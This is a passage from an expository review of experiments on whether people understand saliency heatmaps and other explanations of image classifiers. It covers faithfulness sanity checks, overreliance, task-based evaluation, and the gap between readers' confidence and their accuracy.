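People given concept maps were significantly more accurate than every other group, which supports the prediction that people make fewer mistakes when an explanation contains more of what they need. But they rated the maps as the least clear explanations, and the researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some people. Integrated gradients received some of the highest ratings for clarity, even though people who used it did little better than guessing.

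The study doesn't show that participants needed the concepts that ordinary heatmaps leave out. They knew in advance to look for the influence of a border, and because a border is a location, an accurate ordinary heatmap could have given them the answer. The concept group also saw more pictures than the others, and the extra pictures may have helped by showing borders in several examples. A stricter test would use two networks that rely on the same part of a bird for different reasons, such as the colour and the shape of its head, and ask participants which network was which. They should do no better than guessing with ordinary heatmaps, but much better with concept maps.

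Readers also have to interpret the concepts. The software shows example pictures but doesn't name the concept they illustrate, and "red spot" and "black eyes" are the researchers' descriptions. When all the examples were birds, it was hard to tell which of their many shared features mattered. Adding pictures of other things made this easier. Some channels remained obscure, including several that responded to a koala's face. One channel responded to the writing in watermarks on photos of safes and can openers, but also to spiders' webs and a puma's whiskers. Someone who had seen only the examples with writing could easily conclude that the network had found text on the puma's face.

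## The view that a heatmap should be judged by the task it serves

Suppose a heatmap of a dog on a lawn shows red across the grass and very little on the dog. The map doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the animal is a dog, since that is obvious from the photo. For someone checking whether the network relies on backgrounds, it is a useful warning, even though it doesn't show how the network used the grass.

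According to the fourth view, researchers should therefore pick a task, measure how well people do it with and without the heatmap, and judge the map by the difference. Asking whether people understand heatmaps in general makes little sense on this view. If a reader has a false idea of how the network works but does the task just as well, the idea has done no harm. If people do worse with the map, whoever gave it to them probably chose the wrong tool for the task.

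The view predicts that the same kind of map, given to equally careful readers, will help with one task and be useless for another.

### Working with imperfect machines

The view comes from human factors research, the study of how people perform when they work with machines such as aircraft controls or airport scanners. Researchers in this field studied imperfect automation long before neural network heatmaps existed.

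One of their recurring findings is *complacency*. People who have seen an automated system work reliably stop checking it carefully, so they notice its failures late or not at all. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Tim Miller, 2023) traces it to the assumption that a machine "must be right". People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when they would have accepted the same advice from a person. Müller describes experiments in which people caught some of a system's errors but overruled it so often when it was right that they lost more than they gained.

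In this research, the closest thing to a heatmap is the *visual cue*, a mark that a system puts on part of an image to attract attention. Suppose software draws a box around a suspicious object in an X-ray of a suitcase. If the object is a knife, the screener will probably find it faster. But attention is limited, and a screener studying the box may overlook a second knife outside it. In the research that Müller summarises, correct cues consistently helped people inspect images, while incorrect ones made them miss targets and report some that weren't there.

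A heatmap looks like a cue, but it marks what the network's output depended on, whereas the box marks where the knife probably is. If the network responded to the knife, the red patch can also work as a cue. If it responded to a sticker on the suitcase, a screener who treats the heatmap as a cue will search in the wrong place, even if the heatmap is faithful.

### What 68 studies found

In 2024, Müller reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications that measured how heatmaps affect people's performance with images. The publications date from 2016 to early 2024, so the networks are old by now, most often versions of ResNet. Forty-seven of the studies included a condition without heatmaps for comparison.

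| Effect of heatmaps | Studies that found it at least once | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to 155% because one study can appear in several rows. If researchers test four kinds of heatmap, and one kind helps, one does harm and two make no difference, their study counts once in each row. So the table doesn't mean that heatmaps help 55% of the time.

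It also omits the size of the effects, so a gain of one percentage point in a single condition counts as much as a gain of 20 points in every condition. "No effect" can mean that the heatmap was useless or that the study had too few participants to detect a difference. Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages and looks instead at the circumstances in which each result occurred.

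The task was the most important circumstance. In 54.4% of the studies, people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether it relied on something irrelevant. In 39.7%, they had to judge the image, for instance by naming a bird or deciding whether a scan showed a tumour. The rest included both kinds.

Heatmaps helped more often when the task was about the AI, and the evidence was most consistent for detecting biases. There was little convincing evidence that heatmaps helped people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. The few apparent successes mostly came from comparisons with a weak alternative, such as random guessing.

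There were two exceptions, both tasks in which people needed to know where to look. In the first, learners practised telling similar categories apart and received heatmaps as feedback, which made them more accurate in a later test. In the second, experienced chess players chose moves using maps of the board. One kind of map improved their choices, but two others made them worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

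The two types of task also differed in when heatmaps helped. If the task was about the AI, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, because red in an odd place can reveal the mistake. They helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right, because the red then marked features people should look at. This is a problem for using heatmaps to classify images, because someone who needs help with an image usually can't tell whether the AI is right, and so can't tell whether the heatmap will help.

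Müller admits that the line between the two types is blurry. In one study, people judged whether a word fitted part of an image, and in another they accepted or rejected an AI's label. The two tasks had the same structure, but the review counts the first as a task about the image and the second as a task about the AI. You can't tell much from the instructions alone either. Müller's best example is three experiments in which people always had to predict the AI's answer, but heatmaps helped in only two.

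### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, taught people how a network behaves and then tested them on new photos. Three times, participants saw five photos with the network's answers, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven others. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so people couldn't use them to work out the answers and had to apply what they had learned.

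In the first experiment, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third experiments, the network was wrong about half of the photos, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers.

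The table shows how often people correctly predicted the network's answer, averaged over the three tests. The researchers tried real heatmaps and maps that, independently of the network, marked visually striking parts of the photo.

| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | Gradient map | Map unrelated to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 66% | 59% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 83% | 85% | 77% |
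| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 54% | 60% | 56% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 20 points for the huskies and wolves, one of the clearest successes for heatmaps in any study. Gradient maps produced a significant improvement with the leaves, but Grad-CAM didn't. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

The unrelated maps are a valuable control because any coloured picture might make people pay more attention. In the first two tasks, people did better with the successful heatmaps than with the unrelated maps, so extra attention can't account for the benefit. Colin and colleagues also write that the unrelated maps made people worse at predicting the network's answers, and conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures support this only for the animals, since on the leaves people did slightly better with the unrelated maps than with no map.

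The results fit the idea that heatmaps help when location is enough to work out the model's rule. Someone who sees that the red is always on the background can look there and notice the snow. With two kinds of fox, the red may be on the face in both cases, and the reader still has to find out how the faces differ. To test this explanation, the researchers used software to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. The researchers also estimated the maps' visual complexity from how well an image file could be compressed. Complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes, which counts against blaming it on workload.

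The comparison still rests on three tasks that differed in other ways, including the network and people's familiarity with the subject, and each condition had only about 30 people. The fox result matters a great deal in practice, though, because understanding why a network makes mistakes is one of the main reasons to look at a heatmap.

### Deciding whether to sell a flawed model

A person can notice that a network relies on the background and still be willing to use the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

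For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with two kinds of heatmap and 3 with the third. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers of this model said that the heatmap didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected much more firmly a model whose training data contained wrong labels, giving it medians of 1, 2 and 1. But they did so mainly because its answers were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap.

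All of these ratings came from people who saw heatmaps, so they don't show how much the maps contributed. In a later study of 200 people, the researchers added a group without explanations and told only some participants that the model might rely on something irrelevant (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

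| | Sound model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned, no explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Not warned, heatmap | 4 | 3 |
| Warned, no explanation | 3 | 4 |
| Warned, heatmap | 4 | 3 |

Among people who had received no warning, those without explanations rated both models equally, while those with heatmaps rated the flawed one a point lower, at 3. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. So the heatmaps helped, but people still didn't reject the flawed model, since 3 is a neutral rating. The only group to give it a median below 3 had received the warning and seen scores from TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier. That group's median was 2.

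The third row is a reason for caution about the details, because the warned group without explanations preferred the flawed model to the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the study spread its participants over 16 combinations of model, warning and explanation.

Finding an unknown flaw is also harder than these ratings suggest. In another part of the 2022 study, the researchers added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained a network on the X-rays. The network learned to rely on the tag. A heatmap can mark the tag only on an X-ray that has one, so a tester who looks only at other images may never see the problem. The heatmap methods also gave false alarms, because they tended to colour the tag even when the network didn't rely on it.

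*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown flaws. It proposes a way to score how well explanations do this, but a good score wouldn't guarantee that a tester notices the flaw or acts on it.

Whether the heatmaps in the tester studies were good enough depends on what a company does after a lukewarm rating. If it investigates every model rated 3, a one-point drop could be enough to stop a bad model, but if it sells every model that testers don't firmly reject, the same drop makes no difference.

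### Checking the AI's labels

Heatmaps have a weaker record when people use them to decide whether a particular label is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photos with a network's label and its confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the label. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw three training images with the same label that the network had found similar to the photo.

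The photos came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories, or from a set of 120 dog breeds. The researchers chose them so that the network was right about only a third. The network made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the researchers had altered the rest almost invisibly to fool it. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

| What people saw | Everyday photos | Dog breeds |
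|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Also Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Also Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Also a map unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Also three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The Extremal Perturbation heatmap method searches for a small part of the photo that keeps the label's score as high as possible. With dog breeds, people who saw its maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the label and confidence. The other heatmaps made hardly any difference. The unrelated maps came from software that finds the main object in a photo without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM.

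Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do with the usual mix of photos, in which the network is right much more often. With this mix, heatmaps seemed to help for everyday photos. The network alone scored 80.8%, people with only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people with the best heatmap scored 88.8%. For dog breeds, the network alone scored 81.1%, and people scored lower with or without a heatmap.

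The heatmaps' benefit for everyday photos therefore depends on the mix, and a simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose people without a heatmap accept 90% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, and a heatmap makes them five points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. If the network is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises:

$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.60=0.84\;\longrightarrow\;0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.55=0.87.$$

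If it is right a third of the time, the same change in behaviour lowers their accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.68. They are no better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones in either case. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people accept more labels, so part of the benefit may have come from this. The unrelated maps were an exception and made people reject more.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

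The three similar photos helped with everyday images because people could compare the image with real examples of the label the network had chosen, which a heatmap doesn't let them do. In one case, the network had labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The similar photos showed real lorikeets, with a pattern of blue and orange that the bee-eater didn't have, so people could see that the label was wrong. With dogs, the similar photos often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and people who weren't dog experts couldn't spot the difference.

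Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is *complementary performance*, in which a person working with an AI does better than either would alone. To achieve this, people have to accept the AI's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, which they can do reliably only if they can tell the difference.

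An AI might answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlight a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace. Another AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Both explanations consist of highlighted text, but only the first lets a reader check the answer without reading everything else.

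According to Fok and Weld, an explanation that only describes what the AI relied on can mislead people in two ways. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so the explanation looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason, so someone who notices this rejects a correct answer. Even a person who avoids both mistakes still has to solve the problem themselves.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. By their count, the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in each of those, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three did, but the advantage also appeared without explanations.

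The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing the studies' results. They also count Nguyen and colleagues' study among the 21 failures, although on everyday photos people with heatmaps beat the network alone by up to eight points. Since people shown only the label and confidence did too, the study seems to fit better with the three unclear cases.

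Fok and Weld limit their rule to decisions about single cases and expect explanations to be more useful for finding flaws in a model, which agrees with Müller's review. Their argument therefore does not apply to the heatmaps that showed the wolf classifier relied on backgrounds.

### Why difficult mazes made a difference

People may not bother to check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to.

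A simulated AI suggested an exit from a maze and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that the route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but that following a line through a large maze is much quicker than the tedious work of solving it alone.

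Other participants received the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". The words contained the same information, but people had to trace the route through the maze themselves, and this format did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, people also relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

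These results partly support the workload view, because the same information helped in an easy format but not in a laborious one. However, the easy format helped only when the task was hard. A designer would miss this if they measured how long people take to read an explanation but not how long the task takes without it.

The highlighted route is a complete solution that people can check against the walls, although it looks like a heatmap. A heatmap of the same maze might colour the squares that most affected the AI's choice of exit, but people couldn't work out a route from those squares, however carefully they studied them. The maze results therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they give little reason to expect that heatmaps will do so when people have to judge a single label.

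### High scores and false beliefs

Critics of the task view object that people can perform well and still misread the explanation. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and people alone are right 80% of the time. Any picture that leads them to accept every answer will raise their score to 95%, even if the picture has nothing to do with the AI. Fok and Weld raise this problem about studies in which the AI was much better than the people using it, and ask whether the AI should then work alone.

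The objection applies to Nguyen and colleagues' study, where people did about as well with maps unrelated to the network as with Grad-CAM. Anyone who took the colours of the unrelated maps as evidence of what the network had relied on was mistaken, but their scores did not show this.

Defenders of the task view can reply that understanding the AI isn't always the goal. Someone who wrongly imagines that the maze AI explores one corridor after another, as a person would, will still notice that its route goes through a wall. Correcting this belief would take time without helping anyone find the exit.

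People who hold this view can add that if a false belief matters, it must make people fail at some task, and researchers should test people on that task. Colin and colleagues did much of this by testing people without the heatmaps, often on photos that the network got wrong. A participant who had merely learned to trust the network, or who had misread the maps, would have struggled to score highly.

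This is a good reply as long as researchers know which tasks people will face. Suppose a tester sees red on the heads of 50 long-haired dogs and concludes that the network recognises dogs by their ears, when it actually responds to long fur. The tester correctly predicts that the network will recognise the next 50 long-haired dogs, and approves it. Then a dog groomer installs it, and it misses every dog with a shaved head. A test with shaved dogs would have exposed the mistake, but a tester who was sure about the ears had no reason to include any.

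## Whether a more accurate explanation is better understood

According to all four views, people misread heatmaps mainly for reasons other than errors in the maps, so many misreadings would remain even if the maps were perfectly faithful. Under the projection view, a faithful map could even worsen people's understanding, as with the network that labelled a photo "dog" because of a tennis ball. Researchers who develop heatmap methods, however, usually try to make the maps more faithful because they assume this will help people understand the model.

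### Maps that survive the loss of everything the network learned

People can't judge a heatmap's faithfulness by looking at it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether its heatmaps changed. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until none of the original weights remained. A network with random weights can't recognize objects, so its heatmaps should look very different from before.

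Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of it they scrambled. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient map, but sets negative values to zero along the way, which produces crisp outlines.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what the images show, so it can only guess the label of a new one. Yet for a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

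The researchers compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any network, and the two looked very similar. A reader would see much the same outline of a bird if the network had learned nothing, even though the outline seems like a good explanation for the label "bird".

With integrated gradients, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. A display that colours each pixel only by the size of its score hides the change in signs. The shape remains because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so parts of the picture remain visible in the map.

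Passing the first test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise would pass with top marks. A common measure of how similar two maps are includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps before and after scrambling, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the map seems to have changed completely.

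Parts of a faithful map may also rightly stay the same when the network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, and a correct map should leave it blank both before and after the scrambling. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did badly when they scrambled the network but clearly beat simple gradients when they covered parts of the picture. The two measures of faithfulness therefore rank the maps differently.

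Researchers still use the scrambling test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it alongside other checks and acknowledges its shortcomings. In a table published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey list Guided Backpropagation as failing both tests, but their evidence is the 2018 paper, so this isn't a new confirmation.

### Moving the highlight by a known amount

None of those tests involved readers. Baer and colleagues tested whether people understand faithful maps better by giving them maps that were wrong by a known amount. They generated curves of 200 time points from random ups and downs, then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) spanning 30 points. The random peaks and valleys were about the same size as the added one, so people couldn't tell which one mattered without help.

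A heatmap over the curve provided that help. In the most accurate condition, it covered exactly the 30 points that determined the class. In the other three, the researchers shifted it left or right so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of those points. A 70% map was therefore shifted by only nine points. The maps looked equally smooth and colourful in all four conditions.

Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree took part, about 50 in each condition. They were told that an AI had classified the curves. In 20 training trials, they predicted its answer and then saw whether they were right. They then made predictions in 20 test trials without feedback. Someone who understood the rule would check whether the highlighted part contained a peak or a valley and answer accordingly. The map didn't reveal the answer, because it looked the same over a peak as over a valley.

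| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower with maps at 70% and 55% overlap than with perfect maps. At 85% overlap, the estimated loss compared with perfect maps was 6.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so a small error in the map might lower accuracy considerably or not at all.

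There was no significant loss between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, which would mean two extra mistakes in 20 trials. They think the overall pattern suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

The flattening may have a simpler cause, which is that people with 70% maps were already only 4.4 points above guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall. From 100% to 70% overlap, accuracy fell by about half a point for every point of overlap lost. At that rate, it would have reached 47% at the lowest overlap level, which is below chance. The averages therefore fit a steady decline that stops around chance.

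It took surprisingly little displacement to produce this result, since a 70% map still covered most of the peak or valley. One possible reason is that the shifted map also covered a stretch of irrelevant curve, and people looked for a pattern in the combination. Some may have noticed that the highlighted part was rising or falling and tried to use that as the rule. If so, they correctly read a map that was wrong. The study had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the 70% maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

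### Perfect maps that many people could not use

Almost nobody shown perfect maps scored near that group's average of 69%. Their scores fell into two clusters, one high and one near chance. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. With 70% and 55% maps, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

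The researchers can't explain why so many people failed with a perfect map. The difficulty of the task can't account for scores near chance, because others managed 80% or more with the same kind of map. It might account for some mistakes, since the random part of a curve can mask the peak or valley even for someone who applies the rule perfectly. A few people seem to have ignored the curve. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across all conditions described only the heatmap, saying, for instance, that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

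People could also succeed without understanding the rule. Among the 23 people who did well with perfect maps, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the overall trend, how much the curve varied, and the position of the highlighted area. Luck can't explain the scores of the 11 who didn't describe the right rule, because someone who guesses gets 16 or more right out of 20 only about six times in a thousand.

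These participants may have learned which shapes went with which class without being able to describe them, much as people can recognise a face they couldn't describe. The descriptions were also short and sometimes hard to score, and the two researchers who scored them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. But some participants may have had a false idea of the rule that happened to give the right answers for these curves. A test that asks only for predictions can't distinguish them from participants who had learned the real rule.

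Conversely, of the 17 people who described the right rule with 85% maps, nine scored below 80%. Some may have written "peaks" without knowing which peaks mattered, and others may have known the rule but looked in slightly the wrong place.

### The best computed scores and the most useful map

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly compared existing heatmap methods. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photos from one category, along with the map for each photo. They estimated what percentage of photos in that category the network labelled correctly, and predicted whether it would label each of six more photos correctly.

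The researchers also computed seven scores for the maps, three of which measured faithfulness. The other four measured how concentrated the maps were, how much they changed when the picture changed slightly, and how well they matched the object's location.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed scores on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
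| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores, but people did best with Grad-CAM. The differences in people's results between methods were small. Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, but better than Guided Backpropagation only at estimating the network's accuracy. With every method, people's error rate was not far from the 50% that guessing would produce.

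Guided Backpropagation won on two of the three faithfulness scores and Grad-CAM on the third, but Guided Backpropagation's maps had stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network in 2018. We therefore can't conclude that people did better with a less faithful map. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness is essential, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Given the 2018 results, an auditor who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

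The researchers also checked whether people judged a category more accurately when its maps had better scores. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, estimates tended to be better when the maps had better scores on one faithfulness measure, which is based on removing the most important pixels first. Better scores on each of the other two measures were associated with worse estimates for one method. With only 12 categories and 21 separate tests, a few unusual categories could have produced any of these results.

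Other comparisons have also found little connection between computed scores and what people can do with an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores correlated only poorly with how well people and AI performed together, and Colin and colleagues found no clear link with how well people predicted a network's answers. Müller concludes that computed scores can't be used to tell whether a heatmap is useful. For counterfactual explanations, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found generally weak correlations between seven computed scores and the ratings 167 people gave to 85 explanations. However, the study measured people's opinions of the explanations, and it included too few explanations to detect anything but strong correlations.

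### Why comparing methods cannot isolate faithfulness

Heatmap methods differ in much more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces soft blobs, Guided Backpropagation fine outlines, and LIME patches with sharp borders. In the 2025 comparison, people saw the Grad-CAM blobs on top of a clearly visible photo. With LIME the photo was faint, and with Guided Backpropagation it was missing from the map, although the original appeared directly above. People may have done better with Grad-CAM simply because they didn't have to match the map to a separate picture, which would support the workload view.

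*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a missing attribute, such as zero, the average, or values from other cases. All eight appeared in the same bar chart, so the display did not differ between versions. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and suspicious payments. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. Reviewers did not tend to find the versions with better computed scores clearer, and they were less confident when the importance was concentrated in a few attributes, which designers often assume is helpful.

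This is better evidence than a comparison of maps that look different, but the eight versions still differed in several properties at once. Also, the reviewers judged the cases rather than the model, so they could have understood the model better without making better decisions.

Highlighted regions can differ in how much people learn from them. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) showed people only the parts of a picture that a method had selected and asked them what the picture was. With Grad-CAM's selections, people did well on rooms and landscapes but badly on single objects, while the reverse was true for a method called XRAI. A study that used only one type of picture could therefore have found either method better, depending on the type.

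The term "faithfulness" can easily mislead, even in a study whose result seems to favour it. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim studied blurred photos, for which Grad-CAM maps often shift away from the main object. They trained a network to produce maps for blurred photos that resembled the maps for the sharp originals. With slightly blurred photos, people who saw the corrected maps named the wrong object 9.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for those who saw the ordinary maps. The corrected maps made no such difference with sharp or very blurred photos.

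But Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it matches the one for the sharp photo. They acknowledge that the ordinary maps reflected how the ordinary network handled the blurred photo, even when the maps marked the wrong thing. The corrected maps helped because they pointed to the object people were trying to recognise. This makes them good visual cues, but it doesn't show that people understood the network better.

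Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by varying only the position of the highlight between groups. If people with 70% maps did worse than people with perfect ones, neither the colours nor the sharpness of the maps can be the reason.

This control made the study less realistic. Instead of an AI, the researchers used a rule they had written themselves, which relied on a single region of each curve. A real network may use several regions in combination, and a real heatmap may miss some of them or add false ones instead of shifting to one side. Nobody knows where existing methods would fall on the scale from 100% to 55%, so an engineer can't use the results to decide whether to switch from LIME to Grad-CAM. Because the rule always gave the correct class, the study also couldn't test whether an accurate map helps people notice that an AI is wrong.

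### What each view can claim

The experiment with the curves shows that faithfulness matters, since nobody did well with maps that were nine points off. It also shows that faithfulness isn't enough. The missing-information view explains this most naturally, because even the perfect map showed people only where to look, not what to look for. Some people still worked out the rest from the feedback in training, so the missing information made the task harder but not impossible.

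These results give little support to the projection view. People have few beliefs about meaningless curves, yet most participants still failed to find the rule. Defenders of the view can reply that the researchers chose the curves precisely to keep such beliefs out, so the study doesn't show how people read a heatmap of a dog. The participants who described only the colours may have found it too much to consider the map and the curve together, which would support the workload view, but the study didn't measure effort. The 11 people who predicted well without describing the rule had understood enough for the task they were given, which fits the task view, but we don't know whether they would have coped with a different task.

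A new version of the experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Everyone would receive perfect maps, and some participants would also read that the AI uses the shape of the curve inside the highlighted part. If missing information is the main obstacle, most of those who would otherwise score near chance should succeed. Another group would see the highlighted part enlarged, which makes it easier to examine but adds no information. If the workload view is right, enlarging it should help about as much as the added information.

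To test for projection, the researchers could present the curves as heart rates and the classes as "resting" and "exercising". A peak would mean "exercising" for half of the participants, as they would expect, and "resting" for the other half. If the second group kept making mistakes despite the added sentence and the enlargement, their beliefs about heart rates would be the likely cause.

Finally, everyone could answer a counterfactual question, such as whether the AI's answer would change if a peak outside the highlighted part became a valley. If the enlargement helped people most with predictions and the sentence helped them most with this question, neither explanation would be better in general, which would support the task view.

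## Whether readers notice that they have misread an explanation

In Baer and colleagues' experiment with the curves, people whose maps were off by nine points or more predicted the AI's answers hardly better than by guessing. Yet 40% of people with 70% accurate maps and 37% of those with 55% accurate maps said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect maps.

A misreading does less damage if the reader doubts it. A tester who isn't sure whether a network relies on a dog's ears or its fur can try more photos or ask someone. Doubt also matters in research, where explanations are often evaluated by asking readers how clear or helpful they found them. If misreading an explanation feels the same as understanding it, these ratings could favour the explanations that mislead people most.

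It matters what a rating measures. *Ease* is how little effort an explanation took, and *confidence* is how sure someone is of a particular answer. *Trust* is willingness to rely on the model, and *perceived understanding* is the belief that one knows how it works. Readers can find a heatmap easy and trust the model, yet admit they have no idea why the head mattered.

### Confident answers at chance level

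In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 16 pictures with heatmaps. For each one, participants judged, yes or no, whether the AI's prediction was correct. They also gave their confidence as a percentage and rated their effort. The maps came in three colour schemes: blue-white-red, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

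Participants judged 51.4% of the predictions correctly, and their average confidence was 73%. Guessing would give 50% on a yes-or-no question. They accepted 69.6% of the AI's correct predictions and 66.8% of its wrong ones, assuming the paper uses its accuracy terms in the usual way. Those figures imply that the AI was right about half the time:

$$0.5\times0.696+0.5\times0.332=0.514.$$

Someone who accepted everything would therefore also have scored about 50%.

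How overconfident people were depends on what they meant by a percentage. If 73% meant they expected to get 73 out of 100 such questions right, they were about 22 points too confident. If they used 0% for a pure guess and 100% for certainty, 73% meant they expected to be right about 87% of the time, so the gap is larger. Many people probably just meant "fairly sure", in which case the gap can't be calculated exactly. The averages also don't show whether people were more confident about the answers they got right.

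The low accuracy may not be due to the heatmaps. Labarta and colleagues suggest the task or the display could have contributed. Some participants may also have been careless. About 58% claimed intermediate or advanced experience with AI explanations, which seems high for an online sample. People who click at random will average 50% accuracy, whatever confidence they report.

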